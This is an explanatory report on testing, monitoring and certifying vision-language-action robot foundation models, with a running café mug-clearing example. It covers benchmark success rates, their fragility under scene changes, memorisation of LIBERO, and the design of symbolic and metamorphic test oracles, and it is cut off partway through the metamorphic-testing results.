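# Quality assurance for robot foundation models: testing, monitoring and certification

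## Robot foundation models and what quality assurance means for them

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on a broad collection of images, text and recorded robot movements, that developers can adapt to many tasks and machines. The most prominent kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. Quality assurance means gathering evidence that a robot running such a model will do its job well enough, and without hurting anyone, where it will be used. Software engineers have done this for ordinary programs for decades, but much of their practice relies on features of those programs that a VLA model lacks.

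### From camera image to movement

Take, as an example, a robot arm that clears mugs from a table where people are sitting. The arm has a two-finger gripper, a camera above the table and a tray beside it. Somebody says "clear the mugs", and the task is complete when every mug stands on the tray. Some mugs still hold hot coffee, and people keep reaching across the table. In robotics, a policy is whatever maps a robot's observations to its actions, and this arm's policy is a VLA model.

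Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *VLATest*, describe the common control loop, which for the mug arm runs as follows:

1. A tokenizer cuts the instruction *T* into tokens, small units that the network represents as vectors of numbers. A visual encoder turns the first camera image *I*₁ into tokens too.
2. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, takes the joined sequence and predicts action tokens *A*₁.
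3. A final layer converts *A*₁ into seven numbers: three for how far the gripper should move along each axis, three for how it should rotate, and one for opening or closing it.
4. The arm makes that small movement and the camera takes a new image *I*₂. The transformer now receives the longer sequence {*T*, *I*₁, *A*₁, *I*₂} and predicts *A*₂.
5. The cycle repeats until the mugs are on the tray or a step limit runs out. One such attempt, from instruction to success, failure or time-out, is an episode.

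Many newer models output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, at each query. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) writes the chunk as [*a*ₜ, *a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*ₜ₊H₋₁], which the model produces from an observation *o*ₜ containing the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint state. The paper cites one model with a chunk length *H* of 4 and another with 50. Chunk length affects how quickly a robot can react to people nearby. If an arm executes 50 commands a second and finishes each chunk of 50 before it queries the model again, a hand that enters its path just after a query has no effect on the movement for almost a second. Engineers can shorten this delay by executing only the first part of each chunk, but the model must then run more often.

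Models also differ in how they produce the numbers. A token-output model divides the range of each number into bins and predicts a bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. It assigns a probability to every bin, which gives at least a rough indication of how uncertain the prediction is. A diffusion model starts with a noisy chunk and removes the noise over several passes, using the images, the instruction and the joint state in each pass. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 works this way.

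Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. During training, developers mix a demonstrated chunk *A* with random noise *ε* in a proportion *s* between 0 and 1, giving *sA* + (1 − *s*)*ε*, and train the network to predict the direction *A* − *ε* that leads from the noise to the demonstration. At run time, the controller starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps along the predicted direction. Both methods produce smooth movements, but neither directly supplies the per-bin probabilities of a token model. Because both start from random noise, the robot can move differently on repeated attempts at the same scene with the same instruction. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a deterministic program.

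Current products often pair the VLA model with a second network. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model observes the room, breaks a request into steps, hands each step to the VLA model and tracks progress. If the mug arm worked this way, it could fail because the reasoning model chose the wrong mug or because the VLA model mishandled the right one, so quality assurance would have to examine the two models together.

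### Reliability, robustness and safety

Reliability is the probability that an episode succeeds under the robot's operating conditions, meaning the tasks, objects, places and people it is meant for and how often each occurs. The success rate, the share of episodes in which the task's goal condition was met, estimates that probability well only if the tested episodes resemble the operating conditions. Small failure rates add up quickly. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them mistakes. If the mug arm has a 96% chance of moving each mug correctly and the attempts are independent, it gets all six mugs on a table right only about 78% of the time (0.96⁶).

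Robustness is whether a robot can still do its task when conditions change, such as when the afternoon sun comes in, a cleaner knocks the camera a few centimetres, or a guest says "take the cups away" instead of "clear the mugs". A claim of robustness is meaningless until someone states which changes it covers and how large they are. A robust robot can also be unreliable. An arm that succeeds in 40% of episodes under every kind of lighting is robust to lighting, but it still fails in most episodes.

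Safety is about whether a robot causes harm. An arm that puts all six mugs on the tray but injures someone by splashing coffee on their wrist has still completed its task, while an arm that freezes halfway has failed but most likely hurt no one. Task success and safety have to be recorded separately because improving one can worsen the other. For example, a faster arm may clear more tables before the time limit but hit harder in a collision.

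Safe behaviour that a model has learned also differs from a safety function that engineers have built and rated. Parada reports that the reasoning model in Gemini Robotics 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, as it stood in January 2026, cautioned that a similar feature in the company's models was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A learned stop may work nearly every time, but people near the robot need a way to know whether it does.

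### Four ways to gain confidence

Testing means running the robot, or a simulation of it, in chosen situations and judging what happens. A tester might set out 200 arrangements of mugs and record how many the arm clears. The results apply directly to those 200 arrangements, and extending them to other tables requires an argument about how the tester chose the arrangements.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the policy while the robot is in use and raises an alarm when the policy seems to be failing or about to fail, for instance when the gripper has closed twice without grasping anything. An alarm protects people only if it comes early enough and the robot then responds safely. Simply stopping can be unsafe, for example when the robot is holding a full mug over someone's lap.

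In engineering, verification generally means any check of a product against its specification, including tests. Neural network researchers often use the word more narrowly to mean formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification for every input in a defined set. For example, one could try to prove that the gripper never exceeds a set speed while a person is within half a metre. Such a proof would cover every case in the set, which no amount of testing does, but it would not cover hot coffee unless the specification mentioned it. It would also depend on the sensors that measure the person's distance.

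In certification, an assessor, usually independent of the manufacturer, examines the evidence and decides whether the robot meets a standard or a legal requirement for a stated use. The certificate adds no new facts about the robot, so its value depends on that evidence and on how closely the robot's actual use matches the stated one.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

A VLA model disrupts every part of the quality assurance routine used for hand-written software. If a programmer had written the mug arm's software by hand, one module would locate mugs in the image, another would compute a grasp, and a third would plan a path around obstacles. Each module would have a requirement ("locate the handle to within five millimetres"), tests for that requirement, and source code that a colleague could review. After a change to the path planner, the team would repeat the tests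 for the planner and whatever depends on it.

Most of a robot foundation model's behaviour has no written requirement. The instruction "Clear the mugs" doesn't specify what to do with a mug that is half full or that a guest is holding. Valle and colleagues point out that people word the same task in many ways and often leave it underspecified, so each instruction needs its own success check. The usual checks cover only where objects end up, so they miss drops and collisions on the way. The underlying difficulty is deciding whether an observed behaviour was correct, which software testers call the oracle problem.

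Reading a robot foundation model's code and parameters does not show how the robot will behave. OpenVLA-7b, one of the models in *VLATest*, has 7.6 billion parameters, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading them how the robot will handle a mug. The program around the parameters is comparatively short, and a single query runs nearly all of the network code. Line coverage, the share of program lines that a test suite executes, is a standard measure of thoroughness, but here it reaches its maximum almost immediately and gives testers no further information. Methods for testing earlier neural controllers also do not transfer easily, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the mix of image and language input, the way each action affects the next prediction, and the size of the models.

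A policy's errors also affect its later inputs. If the gripper closes a centimetre to the left and tips the mug, the next camera image may resemble nothing in the training data, which makes further errors more likely. Suppose a policy has a 0.001 probability of error at each of 300 steps. Roughly a quarter of episodes would then include at least one error. If the policy always recovered by the next step, the arm would spend an average of 0.3 steps per episode off course. If it never recovered, the average would be about 41 steps. Real policies fall somewhere between, since they recover from some errors. Testing the model's predictions only on stored demonstration images, as one might test an image classifier, measures the error rate per step but not how errors affect the rest of the episode.

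Finally, each retraining makes a new system. Training a model to wipe tables can change shared parameters that also govern how it grasps mugs, so no one can know in advance which old test results remain valid. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced its successor 103 days later. At that pace, an assurance method that takes a year per model would finish certifying each model after its maker had replaced it. The July release also included a smaller model that developers can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, and each adaptation creates another system without a test history.

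Established assurance methods still apply to the mug arm's motor drivers, joint limits and emergency stop, which are ordinary engineering. A team can also rerun a whole test suite after every retraining, if it has the resources. These methods fall short for the learned part, which decides where the arm goes.

### The call for new methods

In *VLATest*, software-engineering researchers brought the problem to their field's attention. Wang and colleagues tested seven models, released between December 2022 and June 2024, in thousands of simulated scenes and found them unreliable. They called for better models and "novel quality assurance techniques", and named three directions for further work. The first was offline benchmarking, which would extend their test scenes to more tasks, objects and robots. The second was online risk assessment, which would estimate during operation how far to trust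 the model's next actions, using uncertainty estimation or safety monitoring from other fields. They considered it unclear how well those general techniques would work here. The third was more efficient testing. Their method picked scenes at random, and the experiments took more than 580 hours of GPU time, so they suggested searching for revealing scenes and running the most informative tests first.

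The models in that study are now outdated. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised the success rate for taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table from 29% to 75%, and for closing a toolbox lid from 0% to 93%. These gains do not show that better training will fix the problems assurance researchers raise. A simple test can expose a cup task that fails one time in four, but rarer failures take more trials to find. Users also come to trust the robot more and stand closer to it as failures become rarer. Progress in the models therefore makes assurance harder in this respect, and also more valuable.

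### Deployment in late 2026

Most robots at work today do not run VLA models. The International Federation of Robotics counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year, and almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped. It defines industrial robots by their reprogrammability and number of axes, so these totals do not show how many machines run a learned policy. Rachman and colleagues describe most deployed robots as single-purpose units for repetitive tasks, and say the more versatile AI robots are still glitchy.

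Humanoid robots, for which several developers build VLA models, are far fewer and harder to count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. The second estimate comes from the research firm Counterpoint. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Counterpoint put the total for the first three quarters above 38,000. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) relays the firm's breakdown for the first half, in which over 60% of the robots went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and only 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Theme parks, shops and other public venues drove most of the third quarter's growth, which puts more robots among people who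 have not been trained to work beside them.

The best-known factory trial of a current VLA model took place at Mercedes-Benz. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes how Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids, running Gemini Robotics 2.5 under a separate reasoning model, sorted loose metal brackets into containers on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They succeeded 96% of the time, in what the partners call a proof of concept. 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance dropped only slightly on the move to the real production line. This claim of robustness is encouraging, but it comes without a figure. Google DeepMind also did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics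 2.5* (2026) noted. The 96% could therefore mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000, and the larger trial would give a plant manager much stronger evidence of reliability.

The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into its warehouses over four years, subject to successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

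## What benchmark success rates leave out

Companies have published few figures from factory trials, so most public evidence about VLA models comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed suite of scenes, instructions and goal checks, usually in a simulator. Any research group can run a model on it and report the success rate. LIBERO, one of the most widely used, has four suites of ten tabletop tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with 50 stored starting states per task. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026. The best models now complete more than 98% of its episodes.

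### What the score estimates

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) defines the success rate as *S*(*m*, *c*) = E[*Y* | *m*, *c*], where *m* is the model, *c* is the set of conditions, and *Y* is 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. The conditions include the starting states, the exact text of the instruction, and the number of predicted actions the robot executes before it takes a new camera image. A benchmark score estimates *S* for one fixed *c*. In this notation, reliability is the average of *S* over the robot's operating conditions.

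If the mug arm scores 98% on 50 stored arrangements of the same six mugs, that figure applies only to those arrangements, under the same lamp and with the same instruction. It doesn't estimate how often the arm would succeed when a guest's travel flask is on the table.

### VLATest and the models of 2022 to 2024

Wang and colleagues built VLATest because developers were judging VLA models on a handful of hand-made scenes. Their program generates scenes at random with ten operators, each of which changes one property:

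- the type, position or orientation of the target object;
- the type, position, orientation or number of confounding objects, meaning things on the table that the task does not involve;
- the intensity of the lighting;
- the position or orientation of the camera.

The seven models were three versions of Google's RT-1, the related RT-1-X, Octo-small, Octo-base and OpenVLA-7b. The four tasks were picking up an object, moving one object near another, putting one on top of another and putting one inside another. The whole study used 18,604 scenes and 78,604 runs.

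The seven models' mean success rates on the four tasks were 12.8%, 6.0%, 1.2% and 0.5%, with default lighting and camera and up to three confounding objects. RT-1-400k had the best single result, 34.4% at picking up objects. It had scored 92% on the skills its developers tested. That score would have been a poor forecast of the 34.4%, though the tests were different, so the gap doesn't show that anyone exaggerated.

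To measure robustness, the team took the 1,434 runs that had passed and repeated each one three times with a change. When they made the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, 61.3% still passed. When they moved the camera by up to 5 cm and turned it by up to 5 degrees, 34.0% still passed. Octo's outputs are partly random, so some of its failed repeats would probably have failed without any change. The lighting average is a poor guide to individual tasks, because picking up an object lost more than half of its passes (895 fell to 404), while moving one object near another lost only 5% (423 fell to 403). Nothing about the two tasks obviously explains this difference.

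Unfamiliar objects reduced success more. With 56 household objects absent from the main robot training set, mean success on the four tasks fell by 74.2%, 66.7%, 66.7% and 20.0% in relative terms. In absolute terms, success at picking up an object fell from 12.8% to 3.3%, while success at putting one object inside another was already very low and fell from 0.5% to 0.4%. Rewording the instructions reduced success by 32.8%, 1.7% and 8.3% on the first three tasks and made a negligible difference on the last. OpenVLA-7b, which contains a large language model, picked up slightly more objects with the new wording.

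### Newer models in changed scenes

Later models score far higher on standard benchmarks, and several groups have tested how much of that performance remains when the scene changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven kinds of change, one at a time, to ten models that averaged about 91% on LIBERO. The table gives the drop in percentage points for three of the models and the mean drop for all ten.

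| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Mean of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without changes (%) | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 90.6 |
| Camera viewpoint | −37.4 | −78.4 | −90.9 | −62.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | −59.9 | −87.6 | −44.9 | −60.1 |
| Sensor noise | −20.4 | −14.8 | −69.9 | −39.8 |
| Object layout | −20.0 | −23.8 | −60.9 | −29.7 |
| Lighting | −11.3 | −14.6 | −36.1 | −29.6 |
| Instruction wording | −15.6 | −33.2 | −23.4 | −25.3 |
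| Background | −4.7 | −15.7 | −15.2 | −23.1 |

Some of the spread comes from whether the robot has a second camera on its wrist. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, lost 37.4 points to camera changes with a wrist camera and 78.5 without one. The mug arm has only the camera above the table, so its loss would probably be closer to 78.5 points.

The changes in *LIBERO-Plus* are large, though. According to its supplement, they include moving the camera up to twice as far away or swinging it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, much more than a cleaner would move it by bumping into it. *LIBERO-Plus* also started with 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of its baseline models solved, which left 10,030. Its scores therefore measure success on a deliberately hardened set, and are probably lower than they would be under random changes of the same kinds.

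Newer models lose much less performance under the changes LIBERO-Plus introduces. The original OpenVLA scored 15.6% overall and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6%. For π0.5, the successor to π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives 84.6%, and *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites 85.7%. The highest figure among these 2026 papers is 87.8%, in *ΔWAM* (2026). Its model also scored 96.2% when the robot's starting pose was changed, compared with 6.0% for π0. The fragility of the 2025 models was therefore not inherent to the approach. But the ΔWAM model scores 98.2% on unchanged LIBERO, so the changes raise its failure rate nearly sevenfold, from 1.8% to 12.2%. Camera shifts and large rearrangements remain its weak points. None of these figures covers Gemini Robotics 2.5.

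Real tables change in several ways at once. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues built five test levels, each adding a change to the previous one: small shifts of the objects, larger shifts, rearranged scenes with objects swapped, unfamiliar or altered objects, and reworded instructions. They trained five models on 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks. The success rate of the best model, π0.5, fell from 65.2% at the first level to 53.2%, 36.0%, 24.1% and finally 18.0%, while the five-model mean fell from 39.4% to 8.2%. Rewording lowered the mean by 3.26 points, which the paper calls modest, but that was more than a quarter of the 11.5% remaining after the fourth level, and a slightly larger share than the larger shifts had removed at the second. The low scores are also partly due to the set-up, which gave the models about four demonstrations per task and a time limit of 1.1 times the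 average human completion time.

A success rate doesn't show at what stage an episode went wrong. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with INT-ACT, a suite of 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, harder instructions and distracting clutter. For each episode, the study recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object (which the paper calls "intention"), whether it grasped the object and whether the task succeeded. It tested versions of π0, SpatialVLA, Magma and Octo. The best, a π0 trained on a single robot dataset, came close to the right object in 89.5% of episodes, grasped it in 66.7% and finished the task in 48.9%. In matched comparisons, its success rate fell by 10.1 percentage points when the instruction used unusual verbs, by 18.4 when a description replaced the object's name, and by 24.0 when the instruction also said what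 not to touch.

The "intention" measure is generous, because an arm that merely passes over the object on its way elsewhere gets credit. It still casts doubt on VLATest's conclusion that poor recognition caused most failures with unfamiliar objects. The first step VLATest recorded was a successful grasp, so its results could not distinguish an arm that found the object but failed to grasp it from one that never found it. The conclusion may well be right for Octo, since Octo-base came close to the right object in only 41.5% of INT-ACT episodes. For the stronger models, clumsy execution seems to be the larger problem, at least when the scene is unambiguous. When Fang and colleagues put an orange next to a carton of orange juice and asked for the juice, all the models often went for the wrong object.

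*VLA-Arena* has 170 tasks in 11 suites, which cover safety as well as distractors, extrapolation and long tasks. Each suite has three difficulty levels, and developers may train only on the easiest. Testers can also vary the wording and visuals of any task on separate scales. The paper reports that current models memorise more than they generalise and neglect safety constraints, and that the ranking of models changes between difficulty levels.

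### Have the models memorised the benchmark?

LIBERO makes memorisation easy. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the ten tasks in its Object suite, the target object has the same position in all 50 starting states, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. All of these positions are within 5 mm of where the object stood in the training demonstrations.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) moved the objects and reported that success on the Goal suite fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 and to 38% for π0.5. Some of those failures may be weak evidence of memorization, because a moved object can end up where no policy could handle it. To control for this, Ide and colleagues shifted the target by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the 27 of 50 placements where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. With every model executing ten actions per camera image, X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8%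 to 22.1% and π0's from 87.3% to 12.9%, while π0.5's fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%. A policy can evidently reach 98% on LIBERO whether or not it depends on the object's usual position, and the standard score does not show which policies do.

Three policies tested on LIBERO had not simply memorized the benchmark's 50 stored starting states. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting states from LIBERO's own generator and ran 10,000 episodes per policy, the policies' success rates changed by less than a percentage point. Models seem instead to fit the narrow region from which all such states come. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot works through chains of five tasks, the standard test always starts the blocks in the same poses, although training varied them. Redrawing the poses within the training range cut X-VLA's average from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14.

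Evidence is mixed on whether models use the instructions they are given. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on the Object suite barely changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot tended to fetch the soup. They concluded that models largely ignore language. Ide and colleagues ran a similar swap on the Goal suite, where every model they tested completed the requested task in at least 75.8% of episodes and the original task in none. Differences between the suites probably explain much of the disagreement. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a model cannot learn them without using the words, whereas in the Object suite the scene is mostly enough to identify the task. A model that follows instructions may still have memorised its movements. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*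 (2026) traces failures of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 to instructions that each call up a stored movement.

Extra training can make the dependence worse without lowering the standard score. When Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on individual tasks, its standard score on one task stayed at 100% while its success rate at the shifted placements fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. If the mug arm's owner trains it on demonstrations recorded at one table, it may succeed every time at that table but get worse at others.

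Training on more varied data helps, within limits. Fei and colleagues raised an OpenVLA-OFT model's success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5% by training it on 20,000 varied demonstrations, and *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports a smaller gain for its model, from 79.5% to 82.3%. But an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on the LIBERO-Plus data scored only 0.9% on the easiest level of *LIBERO-X*, compared with 29.0% after training on that benchmark's own data. The LIBERO-Plus data mostly varies how the scenes look and reuses the recorded movements from the original LIBERO.

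### Does a high score show readiness for use?

The inference from "98% on the benchmark" to "ready for the café" relies on several premises, and they are not equally weak.

Benchmark scores often reflect the test set-up as well as the model, so a low score can be as misleading as a high one. The software for LIBERO-Plus appends stray settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to 84.7% of its instructions. When Ide and colleagues removed them, one model's success on the Object tasks rose from 7.3% to 59.0%, though eight of the ten models they tested changed by at most 8.2 points on any suite. The number of actions per camera image also affects scores. On LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 scored 85.7% at its default of 50 actions and 98.2% at ten. In another simulator, X-VLA went from 0% at five actions to 94% at 30.

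A policy can score well on LIBERO without being capable. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network of 90 million parameters that could not read and received a task number instead of the instruction. It scored 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% on the four suites, close to the best published results on all but the last. This does not show that high-scoring models lack ability, only that a LIBERO score cannot establish it. On RoboCasa, a kitchen benchmark with far more varied scenes, the same design scored 18.8%, while the best published result was 79.2%. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence of ability on some benchmarks than on others.

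*The benchmark's scenes resemble those in use.* Most of the evidence above counts against this premise. Suppose 70% of the café's tables look like the test tables, and the arm clears 98% of them. On the other 30%, the mugs stand a hand's width outside the familiar area, and the arm clears only 22%, as X-VLA did. Overall, it clears about 75% of the tables. Calculating this figure requires knowing how often each kind of table occurs, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

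Valle and colleagues pointed out that the usual success checks, which test whether the robot reached the goal, miss drops and collisions on the way. Current models neglected safety constraints in *VLA-Arena*, which suggests that such failures are a real problem. *Is Success All You Need?* looks for a related problem, in which movements get worse under changed inputs even though the episode still succeeds.

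Whether a success rate is high enough depends on the consequences of failure. A 2% failure rate may be tolerable if the arm leaves a mug behind, but not if it spills hot coffee on a guest.

So the inference fails, and for most current models the main reason is that the benchmark doesn't resemble real use closely enough. A high score still gives the café's owner a reason to try this model before one that scores 60%.

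### The case for fixed suites

Benchmark makers can fairly reply that they never promised a forecast. *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research* (2015), which introduced the household objects that VLATest later borrowed, says benchmarks "enable direct comparison with other approaches". Without a shared suite, each laboratory tests its own robot in its own setup, and results can vary with the setup. *RB2* (2022) found that the same pouring experiment in two lab spaces gave performance figures that differed by 20%. A fixed simulated suite removes that source of variation, and anyone can repeat the test cheaply. Jiang and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks but still consider them "perfectly useful" for debugging and for comparing a model with its own earlier versions.

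The reply succeeds for those purposes but is only partly convincing as a defence of rankings between models. X-VLA and π0.5 looked equal on the standard starting states but differed by 67 points on the shifted ones. On the LIBERO-Plus Object tasks, π0 led a version of the small model SmolVLA by 36.5 points with the stray text in the instructions and trailed it by 12.4 points without it. But such reversals were rare. When Ide and colleagues cut five models from 50 actions per image to ten, none of the 40 pairwise orderings across LIBERO's suites reversed. The order of two models seems to be more robust to changes in the test setup than the size of the gap between them.

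They propose keeping the fixed suite and asking developers to publish more alongside the score: the starting states, the instruction text the model received, the number of actions per camera image and the control rate, the action format and time limit, how the developers paired and repeated episodes, and how they picked the final version of the model. For the mug arm, this information would fit on one page, and a café owner could compare most of it with the café's actual tables.

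## Test oracles: deciding whether the robot behaved correctly

Every success rate in the previous section depends on a program that checked each episode and returned a pass or a fail. Software testers call any procedure that decides whether a behaviour was correct a test oracle. An oracle for a list-sorting program is easy to write, since it is easy to check that the output is in order. When a robot acts on an everyday instruction in an ordinary room, people may disagree about what the correct behaviour was, and even when they agree, it may be hard to check automatically. Running more tests doesn't help with this oracle problem, because a faulty oracle makes the same errors on the added tests.

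### Writing a symbolic oracle

A symbolic oracle checks the final state of the scene. Simulators make this easy because they store the position of every object and offer ready-made functions such as "is object A inside region B?". Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *MANGO*, show the oracle that LIBERO uses for "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it". It has two conditions, In(bowl, bottom drawer) and Close(bottom drawer), and both must hold at the end. The equivalent for the mug arm would be

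On(mug₁, tray) ∧ On(mug₂, tray) ∧ … ∧ On(mug₆, tray).

This oracle's verdict depends only on the final state of the scene, not on the states before it.

A test oracle also has to define ordinary words with numbers. In SimplerEnv, the simulator used in most of the studies below, "pick up" means lifting the object at least 2 cm for five consecutive frames, and "near" means within 5 cm, so an arm that leaves the object 6 cm away fails. The success rate therefore depends on limits that somebody chose.

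Symbolic oracles can also be wrong by their own standard. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, ran three models on 500 VLATest scenes for each of four tasks, and engineers reviewed the runs that the oracle had passed. They accepted 908 and rejected 79, for example because the object was already in its goal position when the episode began. The rejected runs were only 8% of the passes, but such errors distort the success rate most when real successes are rare. Of OpenVLA's 19 passes at stacking one object on another, 13 were spurious, so its true success rate was 1.2% rather than 3.8%. *Faster and Better?* (2026) describes another bug, in which the robot and objects returned to their saved positions but the checker still used target positions from a different scene. A tester can detect objects that start in their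 goal position by running the oracle on the starting state, which should fail.

### A broken glass, an unclear request and a refusal

If all six mugs reach the tray but the arm knocks over a glass of water on the way, the symbolic oracle still returns a pass. The tester could add Upright(glass), but would also need similar lines for the sugar bowl, the phone and everything else on the table. An invariant, a condition that must hold at every step, works better. For example, no object except the mugs may move more than 2 cm, and the arm may never touch a person. The movement limit covers objects the tester never listed, but it gives a false alarm whenever a guest moves their own glass. It also misses coffee that spills from a tilted mug, unless the tester limits the tilt as well.

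A robot can reach the right final state by accident. In a cabinet task, Valle and colleagues saw a robot leave a bottle outside the cabinet and then push it in by closing the door. The benchmark's oracle counted this as a success.

Ambiguous instructions cause a different problem. Suppose a guest says "take that cup away" when there are two mugs on the table, one of them half full. If the oracle accepts only the empty mug, a robot that takes the other one fails, although a human waiter might have done the same. The tester could accept either mug, or could require the robot to ask which one the guest meant. A final-state check can't detect whether the robot asked, because asking doesn't move anything. The right choice depends on what the café wants, and the tester should make it before watching any runs, because it is tempting to accept whatever the robot did.

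Sometimes the robot should refuse an instruction, such as one to take a mug that a guest is drinking from. An ordinary oracle, which checks whether the goal condition became true, would mark a correct refusal as a failure. Reversing the check would wrongly pass an arm that simply failed to find the mug. A fairer test pairs this scene with a nearly identical one in which the mug is unattended, and passes the arm only if it leaves the first mug and takes the second.

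### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing makes such comparisons systematic. A metamorphic relation specifies how the behaviour on an original input (the source test) should compare with the behaviour on a changed version of it (the follow-up test), so a tester can use it without knowing the correct behaviour on either. Valle and colleagues give the example of a program that marks anomalies in medical images. If someone enlarges an image by adding an independent region, the program should still mark everything it marked before.

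Their February 2026 study applied the idea to VLA models by comparing the robot gripper's paths. In the table, *d* is the distance between the source and follow-up paths, *δ* is a tolerance, and Δ*p* is the displacement of the target object.

| Relation | Change for the mug arm | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Clear the mugs" becomes "remove the mugs" | *d* ≤ *δ* |
| Added object | A salt shaker appears, out of the way | *d* ≤ *δ* |
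| Brightness | The lamp is slightly dimmer | *d* ≤ *δ* |
| Negation | "Don't clear the mugs" | *d* ≥ *δ* |
| Moved target | A mug stands somewhere else | *α*‖Δ*p*‖ ≤ *d* ≤ *β*‖Δ*p*‖ |

The study measured *d* with the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, with a leash between them. Each may slow down or stop, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. For paths *A* and *B*,

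*d*(*A*, *B*) = min over *u*, *v* of [ max over *t* of ‖*A*(*u*(*t*)) − *B*(*v*(*t*))‖ ],

where *u* and *v* range over all ways of travelling along the two paths without going backwards. Speed has no effect on the result, so a gentle movement and a violent one along the same path have distance zero. One brief swerve, on the other hand, can determine the whole distance.

To see the moved-target relation at work, suppose the arm reaches in a straight line from its rest position to a mug. The tester then moves the mug 0.12 m to the right and 0.16 m further away, so ‖Δ*p*‖ = √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20 m. The paper gives no values for *α* and *β*. With 0.5 and 1.5, the relation holds for any distance from 0.10 to 0.30 m. For two straight paths from the same starting point, the Fréchet distance is simply the gap between their end points, which gives these results:

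- The arm reaches straight to the mug's new position. The distance is 0.20 m and the relation holds.
- The arm ends 2 cm from the mug's old position. The distance is 0.02 m, a violation, because the arm has ignored the move.
- The arm reaches the mug but swings 0.45 m away from its earlier path. The distance is at least 0.45 m, also a violation.
- The arm shifts its reach by 0.20 m in exactly the wrong direction. The distance is again 0.20 m and the relation holds, although the gripper closes 0.40 m from the mug.

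The last result is possible because the formula compares the sizes of the two shifts but not their directions. A symbolic oracle would catch the error. The negation relation has a similar gap, since an arm told "don't clear the mugs" can satisfy it by staying still or by clearing them along a different route. If the arm knocks over the glass in both runs, the two paths agree and the first three relations still hold.

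### Failures found in the 2026 study

Valle and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1 on VLATest's four tasks, with two simulated robots. They started from 1,864 source tests that the symbolic oracle had marked as passed. For each source test, they created one follow-up test per relation, 9,320 in all. They then ran the symbolic oracle on every follow-up and compared its verdicts with those of the relations at three thresholds.

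| Failures found by | Strict (0.1 m) | Medium (0.2 m) | Loose (0.3 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic oracle only | 640 | 1,776 | 2,877 |
| Relations only | 3,527 | 1,991 | 882 |
| Both | 3,655 | 2,519 | 1,418 |
| Total | 7,822 | 6,286 | 5,177 |

(The paper prints 8882 for the loose "relations only" count, but its total implies 882.)

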